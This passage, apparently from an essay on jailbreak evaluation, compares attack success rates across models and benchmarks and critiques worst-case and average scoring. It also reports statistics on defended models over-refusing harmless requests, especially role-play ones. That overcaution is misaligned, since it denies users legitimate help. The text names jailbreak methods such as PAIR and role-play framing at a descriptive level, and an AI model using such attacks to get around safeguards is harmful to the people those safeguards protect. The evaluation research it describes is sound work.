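None of these remedies helps much if researchers publish only an average. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested its 30 attacks on ten models. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the attacks succeeded 9.13% of the time on average, but half of them never worked and one succeeded 82% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, and individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

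MLCommons also tested GPT-OSS-120B and reported a Resilience Gap of 3.3 points. It does not publish each system's results by attack category, because it can't yet calculate reliable margins of error for them. Readers therefore can't tell whether GPT-OSS-120B has a similar weakness despite its small gap.

Even a single attack can succeed on different requests depending on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this with PAIR and an attack that teaches the model a code. A developer who fixes only the failures from the best setting may miss requests on which other settings still succeed. The paper recommends reporting how success varies across settings.

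The worst-case score, which is the highest success rate of any attack on the list, can't fall when attacks are added, so a model may seem to get worse merely because the list has grown. The score also depends on a single attack, and *Jailbreak Foundry*'s rebuilt attacks differed from the published results by as much as 20 points. An average is less sensitive to such errors, which is a good reason to report both.

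A score on a held-out family of attacks would show whether protection extends beyond the attacks a developer prepared for, much as leave-one-dataset-out testing does for detectors. But outsiders rarely know what a company trained on. Dates could help, because a model can't have trained on an attack invented after its training ended. If software can turn a paper into a test in half an hour, a benchmark could report results on older and newer attacks separately. Someone would still have to check whether each new attack belongs to a new family or is a variant of an old attack.

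### Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks

A benchmark that contains only harmful requests rewards a model for refusing everything. Adding ordinary tasks is a weak test for excessive refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two defenses, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks. But the undefended model refused 12.22% of XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the defenses raised that rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

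XSTest tests for refusals caused by alarming subjects. It doesn't test for refusals caused by the form of a jailbreak, such as a role-play story. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a design that can separate the two, in which matched harmful and harmless requests each appear both in plain form and inside the same role-play. Suppose that a model refused the following shares of requests:

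| Request | Plain | Inside a role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 95% |
| Harmless | 2% | 80% |

The second row shows that the model reacts mostly to the role-play. An attacker who found a different framing might get past it easily, and people who wanted help with fiction would find it useless. Yet if every harmful request that the model accepted led to an unsafe answer, its Resilience Gap would be −5 points, which looks like excellent protection.

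The same test could help explain the three negative gaps in the MLCommons results. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals of this kind separately in future. They also suggest that refusing prompts with features of a known jailbreak may do little harm, because few useful requests have those features. That is plausible for scrambled text, but many people have ordinary reasons to ask for role-play, translation or answers in a fixed format. JBDistill doesn't measure such refusals either, although Zhang and colleagues say their method could also generate harmless test prompts.
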